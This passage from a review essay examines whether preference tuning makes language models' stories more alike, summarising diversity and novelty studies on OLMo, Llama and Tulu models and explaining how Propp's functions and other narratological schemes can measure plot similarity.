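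Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, found the opposite. They define novelty as the harmonic mean of originality, *o*, and quality, *q*:

novelty = 2*oq* / (*o* + *q*)

Novelty is the harmonic mean of originality and quality. Originality is the share of an output's n-grams that don't occur in the model's training data, and GPT-4o rates quality. The harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so neither good text memorized from the training data nor original nonsense scores well. OLMo 7B and its tuned version each answered 250 prompts from each of three tasks, once per prompt. The tuned version's answers had higher average novelty on all three tasks.

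| Task | Quality, base to tuned | Share of unseen five-word runs, base to tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing a children's story | 0.77 to 0.85 | 0.37 to 0.42 |
| Writing a line of poetry | 0.39 to 0.62 | 0.41 to 0.71 |
| Solving a practical problem with household objects | 0.46 to 0.62 | 0.52 to 0.56 |

The quality adjustment can't explain the disagreement with Lu and colleagues, because originality rose as well. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the reference corpus may be responsible, since they used the model's own training data and Lu and colleagues used general web text. A phrase can be common on the web but absent from a particular training set, or the reverse. The tasks also differed. Lu and colleagues had models write several paragraphs from an opening sentence, while one of Padmakumar and colleagues' tasks calls for a single line of verse, and that task had by far the largest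 increase in originality. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their result rests on one pair of models. Neither study separates the effect of preference tuning on wording from that of SFT.

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, question whether unusual n-grams are a good sign of creativity. They had 26 professional writers examine passages by people and by models, and collected 8,618 ratings of short expressions. An expression counted as creative if the writer found it novel, sensible on its own and fitting in context. Expressions with rarer n-grams were more likely to be rated creative, with the odds roughly doubling for each standard deviation of rarity. But even in the rarest quarter, writers judged expressions creative in only about 9% of ratings.

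That figure is less damning than it sounds, because the writers marked only about 7% of all expressions as novel, so most expressions in any group would have gone unmarked. The cases where rarity and the writers' judgments disagreed are more informative. About a quarter of the creative expressions were less rare than average. One was "that's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers," which uses ordinary words but struck a writer as vivid and foreboding. GPT-5, by contrast, described a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs," which is rare but which the writers judged out of place. Rarer phrasing was less likely to fit its context in text by the two OLMo models, but human writing showed no such link.

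Saakyan and colleagues also tested how well two scores predicted which of two passages expert writers preferred. The Creativity Index had some predictive value, but it added nothing significant once they included GPT-5's count of novel expressions. A measure that takes context into account may therefore predict experts' preferences better than one that only looks up phrases.

None of this shows whether models' stories have converged. A model could score high on n-gram novelty with no variety by repeating one highly original story a thousand times, or score low despite its variety by writing a thousand different clichés.

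### Variety among good outputs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, do measure variety within a set. They define effective semantic diversity as the variety among outputs that meet a quality threshold. They report that preference-tuned models score higher on this measure than both base models and models trained with SFT alone, which counts against the idea of collapse.

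Their main test uses programs, because a computer can check both their quality and their meaning. Each of 108 tasks specifies the form of the input but not what the program should do with it, and a model writes 32 programs per task. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something on every test input. Two programs have the same meaning if their outputs match on every test. The score is the number of distinct meanings among the valid programs, divided by 32, so 20 valid programs with 12 different behaviors would score 0.375. Preference-tuned models scored higher than SFT models, even though their code was less varied in wording and syntax. They scored higher because they wrote more valid programs, but among valid programs alone, they produced more duplicates.

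For fiction, Shypula and colleagues used ten creative-writing prompts and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the stories. It gave each story points on six criteria of quality, and scored sampled pairs for similarity in content and theme. In the main version, the stories don't have to pass a bar. Each pair's score is

difference between the stories × quality of the first × quality of the second

The researchers compared versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 from different stages of training, including the Tulu models, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the Llama base models. In their main analysis, preference tuning raised effective diversity, which adjusts for quality, by about 1.5 standard deviations over SFT. Without that adjustment, preference tuning lowered the judged difference between stories by about 2.4 standard deviations.

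The individual scores listed in the paper are less favorable to preference tuning. They allow 21 comparisons between an SFT model and a preference-tuned model from the same family with the same prompt format. Quality rose and the unadjusted difference between stories fell in all 21, but effective diversity rose in only 10. With one prompt format, for example, DPO raised the quality of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model's stories from 59% to 89% and cut the difference between them from 60% to 31%. Effective diversity fell from 19.8% to 18.1%. In a separate analysis in the paper's appendix, the gains from preference tuning were also smaller, at about 0.6 standard deviations, both with the formula above and with a strict pass mark.

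Whether tuned models have higher effective diversity than their base models depends on who did the tuning. Preference-tuned Tulu models scored higher in 19 of 21 comparisons, but Meta's own chat versions of Llama scored lower in 10 of 12. Both groups were preference-tuned, so preference tuning alone can't explain the higher scores.

Surprisingly, the stories' lexical diversity, measured with EAD, was higher after preference tuning in all 21 comparisons with SFT models. But every score in the study was between 96 and 100 out of 100, and the largest of these increases was 0.63 points. The researchers calculated EAD on four-word runs, nearly all of which are different in any normal prose, so the score has almost no room to vary. The increase is consistent, but it is weak evidence of how varied the stories would seem to a reader. The paper states that syntactic diversity also rose in creative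 writing, but its results for stories include no syntax scores.

These results conflict less than they first appear to, because the measures answer different questions:

| Measure | Question | Result for tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index (Lu and colleagues) | How much of a text's wording is absent from the web? | Lower, mainly for exact wording |
| Novelty (Padmakumar and colleagues) | Is an answer both good and different from the training data? | Higher, in one pair of models |
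| Unadjusted difference (Shypula and colleagues) | How much do two stories differ in content and theme? | Much lower |
| Effective semantic diversity (Shypula and colleagues) | How much variety does a batch offer after a deduction for poor quality? | Higher in the main analysis, mixed in individual scores |

### What a quality bar removes

Comparisons with a base model must account for quality, because a base model may answer a request for a story with a worksheet. When Shypula and colleagues used embeddings to measure the diversity of programs, a base model scored highest although very few of its programs worked. Excluding such failures removes noise.

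Multiplying by quality also lets better writing make up for lost variety. If average quality rises from 60% to 90%, the product of two stories' quality scores rises by a factor of 2.25. The difference between the stories could fall by 55% and the combined score would still go up. A reader who sees only the combined score can't tell whether the stories became more varied or just better written.

The definition of quality can also hide a loss of diversity. One of the six criteria that GPT-4.1-mini applied to fiction was plot logic, including a hook, conflict, rising and falling action, and a resolution. A story with a deliberately open ending may lose points on that criterion, while a hundred stories with the same tidy resolution can all score well. Another criterion rewards originality and avoiding clichés, which helps somewhat, but the judge rates each story's quality separately, so it can't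 penalize an ending for appearing in the other ninety-nine.

The comparison also depends on whether researchers measure diversity per attempt or per good story. Suppose one model writes a hundred stories, of which 20 are good, and all 20 have different plots. Another model writes a hundred stories, of which 90 are good, but those 90 have only 30 different plots. For someone limited to a hundred attempts, the second model is better because it produces 30 good plots instead of 20. But if both models keep writing until each has 90 good stories, the first may have as many as 90 plots, while the second still has about 30. Effective diversity for programs is measured per attempt. Readers mostly encounter stories that someone thought good enough to keep, so the count per good story is more relevant to convergence in what people read.

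Shypula and colleagues ran that kind of comparison for programs but didn't report one for fiction. The program comparison is the one in which the preference-tuned models had more duplicates. The unadjusted difference between stories could have fallen so much partly because incoherent drafts, which differ from everything else, disappeared, and partly because good stories became more alike. Separating the two effects requires comparing stories of similar quality from before and after tuning, using a measure that responds to plot and not mainly to setting.

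## How narratology breaks a plot into comparable parts

To compare plots apart from their settings, a researcher needs a notation that leaves the setting out. Narratology, the study of how narratives work, has produced several such notations. Their inventors wanted to describe folktales, explain how people remember stories or help computers summarize texts, not to measure variety. Each notation records different features of a story, so whether two stories have the same plot depends on which notation the researcher uses.

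### The events and the telling

Most of these notations depend on the distinction between fabula (the events) and syuzhet (the telling), terms that Russian critics introduced in the early twentieth century. French and English writers later used their own terms, and the English ones, "story" and "discourse," cause some confusion. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, prefer "fabula" to "story" because computer scientists often use "story" and "narrative" interchangeably.

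The French critic Gérard Genette described how a telling can depart from the events in order, duration and frequency. Four events from the lighthouse story illustrate the first of these: the board orders the lamp dark, Elias lights it anyway, a boat loses its way, and the boat reaches harbor. A text that opens with the boat safe in harbor and then goes back to the beginning tells them in the order 4, 1, 2, 3. This reverses three of the six possible pairs of events, so a simple reordering score, the fraction of pairs reversed, would be 0.5. A chronological telling would score 0.

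Duration is how much text a stretch of time receives. A writer can give forty years of lamp-lighting one sentence and a single stormy night ten pages. Frequency is how many times the text tells an event compared with how many times it happened. "Every evening he trimmed the wick" covers thousands of occasions in one telling, while a novel with three witnesses may narrate the same event three times.

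Genette's categories describe how a text narrates events and leave out the events themselves, so strictly speaking they can't be used to compare plots. A heist and a rescue at sea have the same form if both texts open with the ending and then go back. The categories are still useful for studying convergence, because a model could invent a new sequence of events every time but always narrate it chronologically, in scenes of equal length.

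### Actions defined by their place in the plot

The best-known notation for events comes from the Soviet folklorist Vladimir Propp. His *Morphology of the Folktale* (Propp, 1968), first published in Russian in 1928, analyzes 100 Russian fairy tales. In several of them, the hero receives a gift that carries him to another kingdom: an eagle from a tsar, a horse from an old man, a boat from a sorcerer, or a ring from a princess, from which young men appear. The action is the same in each tale, although the giver and the gift differ.

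Propp called such a constant a function. A plot function is an action defined by its role in the plot, no matter who performs it. The same physical act can therefore serve as different functions. If a father gives his son 100 rubles and the son uses them to buy a wise cat, the money lets him obtain a magical helper. If a hero receives money for an act of bravery and the tale ends there, the money is his reward.

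Propp found 31 functions. Some prepare the misfortune, as when someone forbids the hero to do something and the hero does it. Then a villain does harm, or a character realizes that something is missing, and the hero leaves home. A stranger, whom Propp calls the donor, tests the hero and supplies a magical agent, such as a horse or a sword. The hero may fight and defeat the villain, undo the original misfortune, return home and escape pursuit. In longer tales, a false hero claims the credit, and the true hero has to complete a difficult task before the impostor is exposed and the true hero marries.

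The performers fall into seven roles: villain, donor, helper, princess (together with her father), dispatcher, hero and false hero. Each role is a group of functions, so a character can have more than one role. A father who sends his son on a quest and hands him a cudgel is both dispatcher and donor. Several characters can also share a role, as when the hero kills a dragon in battle and the dragon's female relatives take over the pursuit.

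No tale needs all 31 functions, but Propp claimed that those present always come in the same order, and concluded that "all fairy tales are of one type in regard to their structure." He also recorded exceptions, including tales in which the hero meets the donor before the misfortune and two in which the fight comes after the pursuit. Propp treated these as inversions or fluctuations of the normal order, and explained two more serious violations by pointing out that the tales were humorous. Explaining exceptions this way makes the rule hard to refute, so it is safer to read the fixed order as a strong tendency.

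The notation discards names, settings, style and motives. Propp held that the characters' feelings and intentions don't affect the course of the action. A hero's quest for a wonderful object unfolds the same way whether his sick father needs it or a wicked tsar hopes he will die looking for it. On this view, two tales have the same plot if they have the same functions in the same order.

### Comparing two coded stories

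Suppose a village has no bell, so a girl sets out to find one. A hermit asks her to tend his fire overnight, and she does. He gives her a lantern that reveals hidden things. She uses the lantern to find a bell and takes the bell home.

In another story, a pirate kidnaps a shipowner's daughter, and a sailor sets out after them. A widow asks him to mend her nets, and he does. She gives him a knife that can cut any rope. He fights the pirate and wins, frees the daughter, sails home and marries her.

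The edit distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Coded as functions, the stories line up as follows:

| Bell story | Pirate story | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Lack | Villainy | Substitution |
| Departure | Departure | None |
| Donor's test | Donor's test | None |
| Hero's reaction | Hero's reaction | None |
| Magical agent | Magical agent | None |
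| | Struggle | Insertion |
| | Victory | Insertion |
| Resolution | Resolution | None |
| Return | Return | None |
| | Wedding | Insertion |

The edit distance is 4. Dividing it by 10, the length of the longer sequence, gives 0.4 on a scale from 0 (identical sequences) to 1 (sequences with nothing in common).

The distance falls to 0.3 if lack and villainy count as one function, and Propp's work supports coding them either way. He points out that a hero whose bride has been kidnapped and a hero who has no bride both lack something and both go on a quest, which is a good reason to count the functions together. He also numbers them VIII and VIIIa. But he gives them separate symbols, and he classifies tales that begin with villainy separately from those that begin with a lack.

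How a coder handles repetition matters more. Fairy tales often repeat an episode three times. In "The Swan-Geese," a girl searching for her stolen brother asks a stove, an apple tree and a river for directions, and rudely refuses the food each offers. In his detailed analysis of the tale, Propp puts the repeated functions in brackets and marks them as trebled. If the widow in the pirate story set three tasks, a coder following Propp's practice could treat them as one test and keep the distance at 0.4. Listing every test and reaction would instead give a sequence of 14 functions and a distance of 8/14, or 0.57.

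The coder also has to decide whether to record events in the order they happen or the order the text tells them. If the bell story opened with the girl's return and then went back to the beginning, chronological coding would give the same sequence as before. Coding in text order would move "return" to the front, which takes one deletion and one insertion, so the story would be 2/7, or 0.29, away from its own chronological version. Propp seldom had to make this choice because his tales are mostly chronological, though he notes that they tend to mention the parents' departure before the warning they gave on leaving.

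Because such decisions can change the distance this much, researchers should settle them before they know which model or person wrote each story. Otherwise they could adjust the rules, even unintentionally, until the expected difference appeared.

A structural measure can also reveal similarities that word measures miss. The bell story could be retold on a space station that lacks a cooling valve. A mechanic leaves to find one, repairs an old robot's arm at its request, receives a scanner from it, finds a valve in a wreck and brings it back. The functions are identical, so the edit distance from the bell story is 0, although the two texts would share few words beyond common ones. Their embeddings would probably also be far apart.

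Counting recurring objects wouldn't find the match either. In *Typological Study of the Folktale*, Meletinsky (1974) observes that many of the fairy tale's motifs also occur in other genres, and credits Propp with showing that the fairy tale depends on the structural units around which its motifs gather.

### Roles, episodes, goals and moods

Later theorists looked for schemes that would apply to more than fairy tales. In the 1960s, the linguist Algirdas Greimas reduced Propp's roles to six positions, called actants, in three pairs: subject and object, sender and receiver, and helper and opponent. An actant need not be a person. In the original lighthouse story, Elias is the subject, a safe passage is the object, duty is the sender, the sailors are the receivers, the lamp is the helper, and the harbor board is the opponent. Mara's story about the condemned tower clock has the same arrangement,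 with the council as the opponent. In the version in which Elias lures ships onto the rocks, the object becomes the cargo, and the board, which takes a share of it, becomes a helper.

The actants thus capture a similarity between Elias and Mara that doesn't depend on their settings. But they don't record the order of events, so if the board opposed Elias at first and later helped him, a coder would need two diagrams and a rule for comparing them.

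Story grammars keep the sequence and add nesting. The psychologist David Rumelhart proposed one in 1975, and Jean Mandler and Nancy Johnson followed with another in 1977. Both describe a story with rules like those that divide a sentence into phrases. In simplified form,

story → setting + episode

episode → beginning + reaction + attempt + outcome + ending

An outcome can contain a new episode, so a long story becomes a branching tree, and two stories have the same plot if their trees match. In the Elias story, the order to darken the lamp is the beginning, his resolve is the reaction, lighting the lamp is the attempt, and the boat's safe arrival is the outcome. Mara's story has the same tree. Unfortunately, so does the story in which Elias wrecks ships, because he also forms a plan, carries it out and gets a result, and the grammar does not record what the plan was.

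Black and Wilensky (1979), in *An evaluation of story grammars*, criticized story grammars on formal and semantic grounds and recommended an approach based on content instead. Part of the dispute was whether these grammars also generate texts that are not stories. An account of mending a leaking tap can have a setting, a problem, an attempt and an outcome, but few readers would call it a story. *A Re‐Evaluation of Story Grammars* (1981) replied that Black and Wilensky had misapplied the theory of formal languages, relied on doubtful analogies with English grammar, and drawn conclusions about non-stories that didn't follow.

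Much of this argument has little bearing on convergence, because a researcher who already has a thousand stories doesn't need a grammar to tell them from repair manuals. The semantic difficulty is more serious, because nobody can label Elias's lighting of the lamp as an attempt without knowing what he wants. A story grammar therefore organizes a reader's understanding of the plot but can't replace it.

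The computer scientist Wendy Lehnert included goals in her plot units, a notation published in 1981. For each character, it records good events, bad events and mental states, such as goals, along with the causal links between them. A bad event that leads to a goal is a problem, and a goal that leads to a good event is a success. The order to darken the lamp gives Elias a problem, and saving the boat is his success. Mara's story has the same pattern. In the story where Elias wrecks ships, his success is also a bad event for the sailors, which the notation records as a link between the characters. This link distinguishes the wrecking story from the other two, which a simple story grammar can't do. But the notation doesn't record what the goals are, so a burglary and a rescue can have the same pattern if both solve a problem for the person who carries them out.

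Software can measure a story's emotional arc without a human coder. In 2016, Andrew Reagan and colleagues assigned happiness scores to common words and averaged them over a window that moved through the text. In more than 1,300 works of fiction from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, they found six basic shapes: a rise, a fall, a fall then a rise, a rise then a fall, a rise-fall-rise and a fall-rise-fall. Two stories have the same arc if their vocabulary becomes happier and sadder at similar points, whatever the characters do.

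This method is difficult to apply to short machine-written stories. The windows were 10,000 words long, ten times the length of a 1,000-word story. With 100-word windows, random error in the averages would be about ten times as large, if word scores vary independently. The scores also don't depend on context. "The storm that had killed his brother was finally over" contains several unhappy words but describes a moment of relief.

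| Scheme | What it records | What it discards | What it means for two stories to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions (Propp) | Actions in sequence, defined by their role | Names, settings, motives, style | The same functions occur in the same order |
| Actants (Greimas) | Who or what fills six positions | Sequence | The same relations hold between the positions |
| Story grammars (Rumelhart; Mandler and Johnson) | A tree of episodes | The content of goals and events | The trees have the same branches |
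| Plot units (Lehnert) | Good and bad events, goals and their links | What the goals are about | The same pattern of problems and successes occurs |
| Order, duration and frequency (Genette) | How the text treats time | The events themselves | The tellings have the same form |
| Emotional arcs (Reagan and colleagues) | The average happiness of the words | Characters, actions and causes | The mood rises and falls at similar points |

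A batch of stories can look uniform in one row of this table and varied in another. If every story had a different set of functions but ended in relief after a crisis, the batch would be varied in its functions but convergent in its emotional arcs. Liu and colleagues recommend developing separate measures for individual features of narrative instead of a single benchmark of narrative quality, and the same approach makes sense for measuring variety.

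### A scheme built on one kind of tale

Propp's list of functions comes from a single collection of Russian fairy tales, so it may not suit other fiction, as Propp himself acknowledged. In a reply to a critic, included in Propp (1984), *Theory and History of Folklore*, he explained that he had called his book *Morphology of the Wondertale* and that an editor changed the title to make it more attractive. In the book itself, he observed that some of Hans Christian Andersen's literary fairy tales are constructed differently, and that even the Grimms' tales follow the scheme less consistently than the Russian ones.

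The scheme also appears to apply more widely. Propp showed that the animal tale of the wolf and the kids follows it, and noted the same structure in some legends and novels of chivalry. In his introduction to the 1968 edition, the folklorist Alan Dundes wrote that studies of African and Native American tales suggest parts of the scheme hold across cultures.

The lighthouse story shows how Propp's list can fail outside these genres. In Propp's tales, breaking a prohibition makes it easier for the villain to do harm, but Elias breaks one and saves a boat. Since a function depends on an action's consequences, his defiance isn't really what Propp calls violation, and the list has no function for disobedience that turns out to be right. Coding it as a violation anyway creates a false match with tales about disobedient children, while leaving his defiance out omits the most important decision in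 the story.

Comparing sequences can still work despite this objection, but the list of functions needs to change. Researchers who study machine-written stories often code broader narrative features instead, such as whether the protagonist's choice resolves the plot. Either list should come from both human and machine-written stories, because categories based on machine-written stories alone might put all the unusual human plots under "other" and make them look more alike than they are.

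### Lévi-Strauss's criticism

The French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss admired Propp's book but published a long critique of it in 1960, which also appears in *Theory and History of Folklore*. He argued that Propp separated form from content and treated only the form as meaningful, so he could explain what all fairy tales have in common but not how they differ. Lévi-Strauss also argued that because Propp's scheme reduces every tale to a version of the same tale, the individual tales can't be recovered from it.

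Lévi-Strauss also denied that the choice of characters is arbitrary. If an eagle and an owl perform the same action in two Native American tales, Propp's method counts only the action. Lévi-Strauss pointed out that the eagle appears by day and the owl by night, and that this contrast has meaning within the system of tales. A plum tree may matter to the tellers for its fertility, and an apple tree for its strong, deep roots. The same argument applies to modern fiction. A landlord in one story and a dragon in another may have identical functions as villains, so comparing functions alone would miss that the first story is about rent and the second isn't.

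Lévi-Strauss also argued that many of the 31 functions are variations on one another. A violation reverses a prohibition, the hero's return reverses the departure, and the difficult task may be another form of the donor's test. He proposed replacing the chronological sequence with a table of these transformations.

The last point is a reason to weight some edits differently from others when measuring similarity. If exchanging lack for villainy counts as half an edit, the distance between the bell story and the pirate story is 3.5/10, or 0.35. But someone has to choose each weight, and each choice can change the result. Adjusting the weights doesn't address the point about content, which requires a separate measure of who fills the roles and what the story is about.

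The case for keeping Propp's approach is mainly practical. A study of thousands of stories needs rules that different people can apply in the same way. Dundes's introduction notes that other researchers can repeat an analysis based on the order of events, whereas analyses of underlying oppositions, like Lévi-Strauss's, are more speculative and harder to repeat. This doesn't show that Lévi-Strauss was wrong about what the tales mean.

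### When coders disagree

Coding a plot takes judgment even with written rules, and Propp acknowledged that a correct analysis requires experience and isn't always easy. In one of his examples, a witch makes the hero choose the best horse from a herd of identical colts. In another, a water spirit makes him choose his bride from twelve identical maidens. The actions are nearly the same, so the coder has to know what happens later to label them. Propp codes the first as a donor's test because the hero obtains a magical horse, and the second as a difficult task because he obtains a bride.

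Sometimes one action has two functions. A prince forbids his wife to leave the house, and a seemingly kind old woman persuades her to walk in the garden. When she goes out, she breaks the prohibition and also falls for the villain's trick. One coder may record two functions and another only one.

Researchers usually check such coding by having two people code the same material. Simple agreement can be misleading because people sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

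κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of a hundred episodes is a donor's test, and each says yes 70% of the time. They would agree on 58% of the episodes by chance alone (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

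Small errors add up when researchers compare whole sequences. If two coders each mislabel one function in ten, and never make the same mistake on the same function, the chance that at least one of them is wrong at any position is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. Their codings of the same ten-function story would be about 0.19 apart, nearly half the distance between the bell story and the pirate story. A study that reports distances between stories should therefore also report the distance between two coders' codings of the same story.

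Random coding errors tend to make similar stories look less alike, but consistent errors can make different stories look more alike. A coder who expects every story to contain a crisis and a resolution may find them in stories that have neither. This applies to a person who has just read two hundred similar stories and to a language model used as a coder. One way to test for it is to include some stories with deliberately unusual plots and check whether the coder records them correctly.

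### Formula in human fiction

Shared structure alone doesn't show homogenization, because much human fiction is formulaic too. Detective novels have a crime, false leads and a solution, and romances usually keep the lovers apart until the end. Propp's main finding was that his 100 tales, all from human tellers, had the same underlying structure. He thought a teller was free to choose which functions to include, how to carry them out, whom to cast in the roles and what words to use, but he observed that tellers made little use of this freedom and rarely invented anything.

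Random plots would therefore be a misleading baseline, because even stories told by humans would look homogenized next to them. Liu and colleagues describe a program that the linguist Joseph Grimes developed around 1960, which picked some of Propp's 31 functions at random, put them in the proper order and filled in simple sentences. If one random plot had seven functions and another had ten, they would share 7 × 10/31, or about 2.3, on average. The pirate story contains all seven of the bell story's functions if lack and villainy count as one, but human tales also share many functions. Every tale in Propp's collection needs a villainy or a lack, and some functions nearly always occur together, such as struggle and victory, or a difficult task and its solution. In the 100 tales, Propp found the first pair 41 times and the second 33 times, but both in a single line of action only three times.

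A more useful baseline is human fiction in the same genre, written to the same prompt and coded by the same rules. Suppose a model's fairy tales are 0.35 apart on average. If fairy tales by different people are also 0.35 apart, the model is about as varied as the genre, at least in its functions. But if the prompt asks only for a story, and people's stories are 0.8 apart while the model's are still 0.35 apart, the model is following a formula that the prompt did not require. This result would not show that preference tuning is the cause, because the base model's stories might be just as similar.

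Stories by a model can also converge in how the functions happen, even if they match human tellers' stories on the functions themselves. Propp's tales contain nineteen main forms of villainy, including kidnapping, theft, spoiling crops, casting a spell and declaring war. If a model used the same functions as the human tellers but began every tale with a kidnapping, its tales would have the same edit distances as theirs but far fewer kinds of villainy.

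## What open training pipelines show about stages and data

When a company releases only its final model, outsiders can't tell which stage of training made its stories alike. For OLMo 3, the Allen Institute for AI also publishes the base model, the training data, and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from after each later stage. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same prompts and see at which stage variety falls, while the architecture and the pretraining text stay the same. They can also search the data for patterns that turn up in the stories.

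Comparing a model's checkpoints after each training stage is the cleanest available test of what causes convergence, short of training new models. But each stage combines a training method, a dataset and a starting model, so a drop after DPO could come from the method or from the answers in the DPO data. The order of the stages also affects the size of each drop. If SFT and DPO each halved a model's variety, the first stage would remove 50 of every 100 points and the second only 25.

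### Earlier comparisons

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT with RLHF and with best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better than SFT models but produced less diverse output, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. Much of this evidence came from summaries. Good summaries of the same text should resemble one another, so we can infer little about fiction from this result.

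*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also followed models through a controlled series of stages. It found that SFT and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of a model's next-token predictions and of its finished outputs. Researchers who track only token probabilities could therefore attribute a loss of variety in stories to the wrong stage.

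In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with versions tuned from them. These were Meta's own tuned version and the Tulu versions after SFT, after DPO and after the full recipe. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base models chose fairly evenly, with a slight lean toward 7. Tuning made this lean much stronger in every version, though least in the SFT version.

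The models also played rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that had access to their probabilities for each possible move, so predictable play lost points. The score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. In rock-paper-scissors, the 70-billion-parameter model scored −15 before tuning, −21 after SFT and −34 after DPO. In hide-and-seek, it scored 51, 6 and −30. SFT accounts for about a third of the drop in the first game and more than half in the second, so which stage looks worse depends on the task, even with the same models and training.

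In a small poetry contest with human judges, the base models wrote the most original poems in every case, while the tuned models seemed to trade originality for pleasantness. This result is about individual poems, not the variety across a set of poems.

### Three routes from one base model

OLMo 3 allows a closer look at the effects of stages and data because its developers post-trained one base model in several ways. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks and sampled 16 answers to each prompt.

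The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data consist of about 2.3 million examples generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT data come from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both groups then go through DPO and RLVR. The RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

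The main measure is mean pairwise embedding distance. The table shows how much each stage changed it, as a percentage of the base model's value. The story prompts come from WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas from Reddit.

| Lineage and task | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
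| Think, story prompts | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| Instruct, story prompts | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |

On story prompts, the effective number of different answers fell from 6.9 out of a possible 16 to about 2.6 in both lineages. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred the final models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. It had already preferred the SFT checkpoints' stories to the base model's in 93% (Instruct) and 97% (Think), so most of the improvement in quality occurred during SFT, as did most of the loss of diversity.

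The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety on story prompts, but the judge preferred their stories only about half the time. Nothing in their training rewarded good fiction. The preserved variety fits the theoretical result that training doesn't change the mix of answers when all the answers earn the same reward. It doesn't show what reinforcement learning would do if it rewarded good stories.

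DPO didn't always reduce diversity. On a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the Instruct model's diversity by 21 points, and RLVR then lowered it by 37. Some of the largest losses were on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, where both lineages kept 22% of the base model's diversity.

On story prompts, variety in wording, measured by EAD, rose from 0.23 in the base model to about 0.80 in the final models, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that tuned models express the same content in varied words. But these stories were sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and base models often repeat phrases within a story at low temperatures. This repetition would lower the base model's EAD without making its stories more alike. At a temperature of 1.0, its EAD was 0.36.

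An inference classifier gave more favorable results, and the paper concludes from them that tuned models still write logically distinct narratives. However, the classifier compared each sentence with the one in the same position in the other story. Two versions of the same plot could easily count as distinct if one opened with an extra line of description.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the narrowing in the Think models, by making them answer without it. On story prompts, the embedding distance rose from 0.20 to 0.25, still less than half the base model's 0.54. Most of the narrowing therefore doesn't depend on the reasoning format.

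### Lost errors and real narrowing

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured the average distance among all answers and among only the correct ones on six tasks with checkable answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the base model's answers were 0.411 apart on average, but its correct answers were only 0.123 apart. For the final Instruct model, the figures were 0.093 and 0.091. The distance fell by 0.318 among all answers and by 0.032 among correct ones, so about 90% of the loss came from losing wrong answers.

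The rest is real narrowing, and its share varied widely between tasks. Karouzos and colleagues estimated it at less than 10% on HumanEval, 38% on another set of programming problems, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions about the form of its answer. These estimates use only problems that a model solved at least twice in 16 attempts. For a base model, these are mostly easier problems, which may have fewer distinct solutions, so the method may understate the real narrowing.

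Narrowing among correct answers reduces the benefit of majority voting, which improves accuracy on mathematics problems by drawing several answers and keeping the most common one. On the school mathematics set, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model was far more accurate to begin with, but its answers were also nearly identical, so voting could add little.

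Stories have no correct answers, so researchers can't divide their loss in this way. IFEval is arguably the closest of the six tasks to fiction, since many different texts can satisfy the same instructions. Most of its loss was real narrowing. That share could be lower for fiction if many of the base model's attempts weren't really stories. The 97% win rate shows that the base model's stories were usually worse, but it doesn't measure how many were incoherent.

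### What the two lineages leave tangled

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lineages to the SFT data and advise developers who want varied output to avoid training on answers from only one or two models. The advice is sensible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of source models, because the two datasets also differ in subject matter and in whether they include reasoning.

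More importantly, the Instruct lineage starts its SFT from the Think lineage's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. On story prompts, the first round of SFT cut the embedding distance from 0.540 to 0.240, and the second round, on the Instruct data, restored a little variety, raising the distance to 0.276. The −49 in the table is the combined result of both rounds, and the effect of training the base model directly on the Instruct data is unknown.

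DPO removed 4 points of variety in the Think lineage and 23 in the Instruct lineage. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model had less left to lose. That can explain only part of the difference, because averaged over all tasks, DPO removed about a tenth of the Think model's remaining variety and more than a third of the Instruct model's. The DPO data also differed, since the Instruct version added longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. On story prompts, however, DPO removed similar shares of the remaining distance, 15% in the Think lineage and 18% in the Instruct lineage.

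### Finishing stories that people started

Another study of OLMo 3, *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), has a human baseline for every story. The researchers cut off human stories after 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of their sentences and had each of four 32-billion-parameter checkpoints finish every passage five times. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 that recruited writers wrote from prompts in workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a free self-publishing site.

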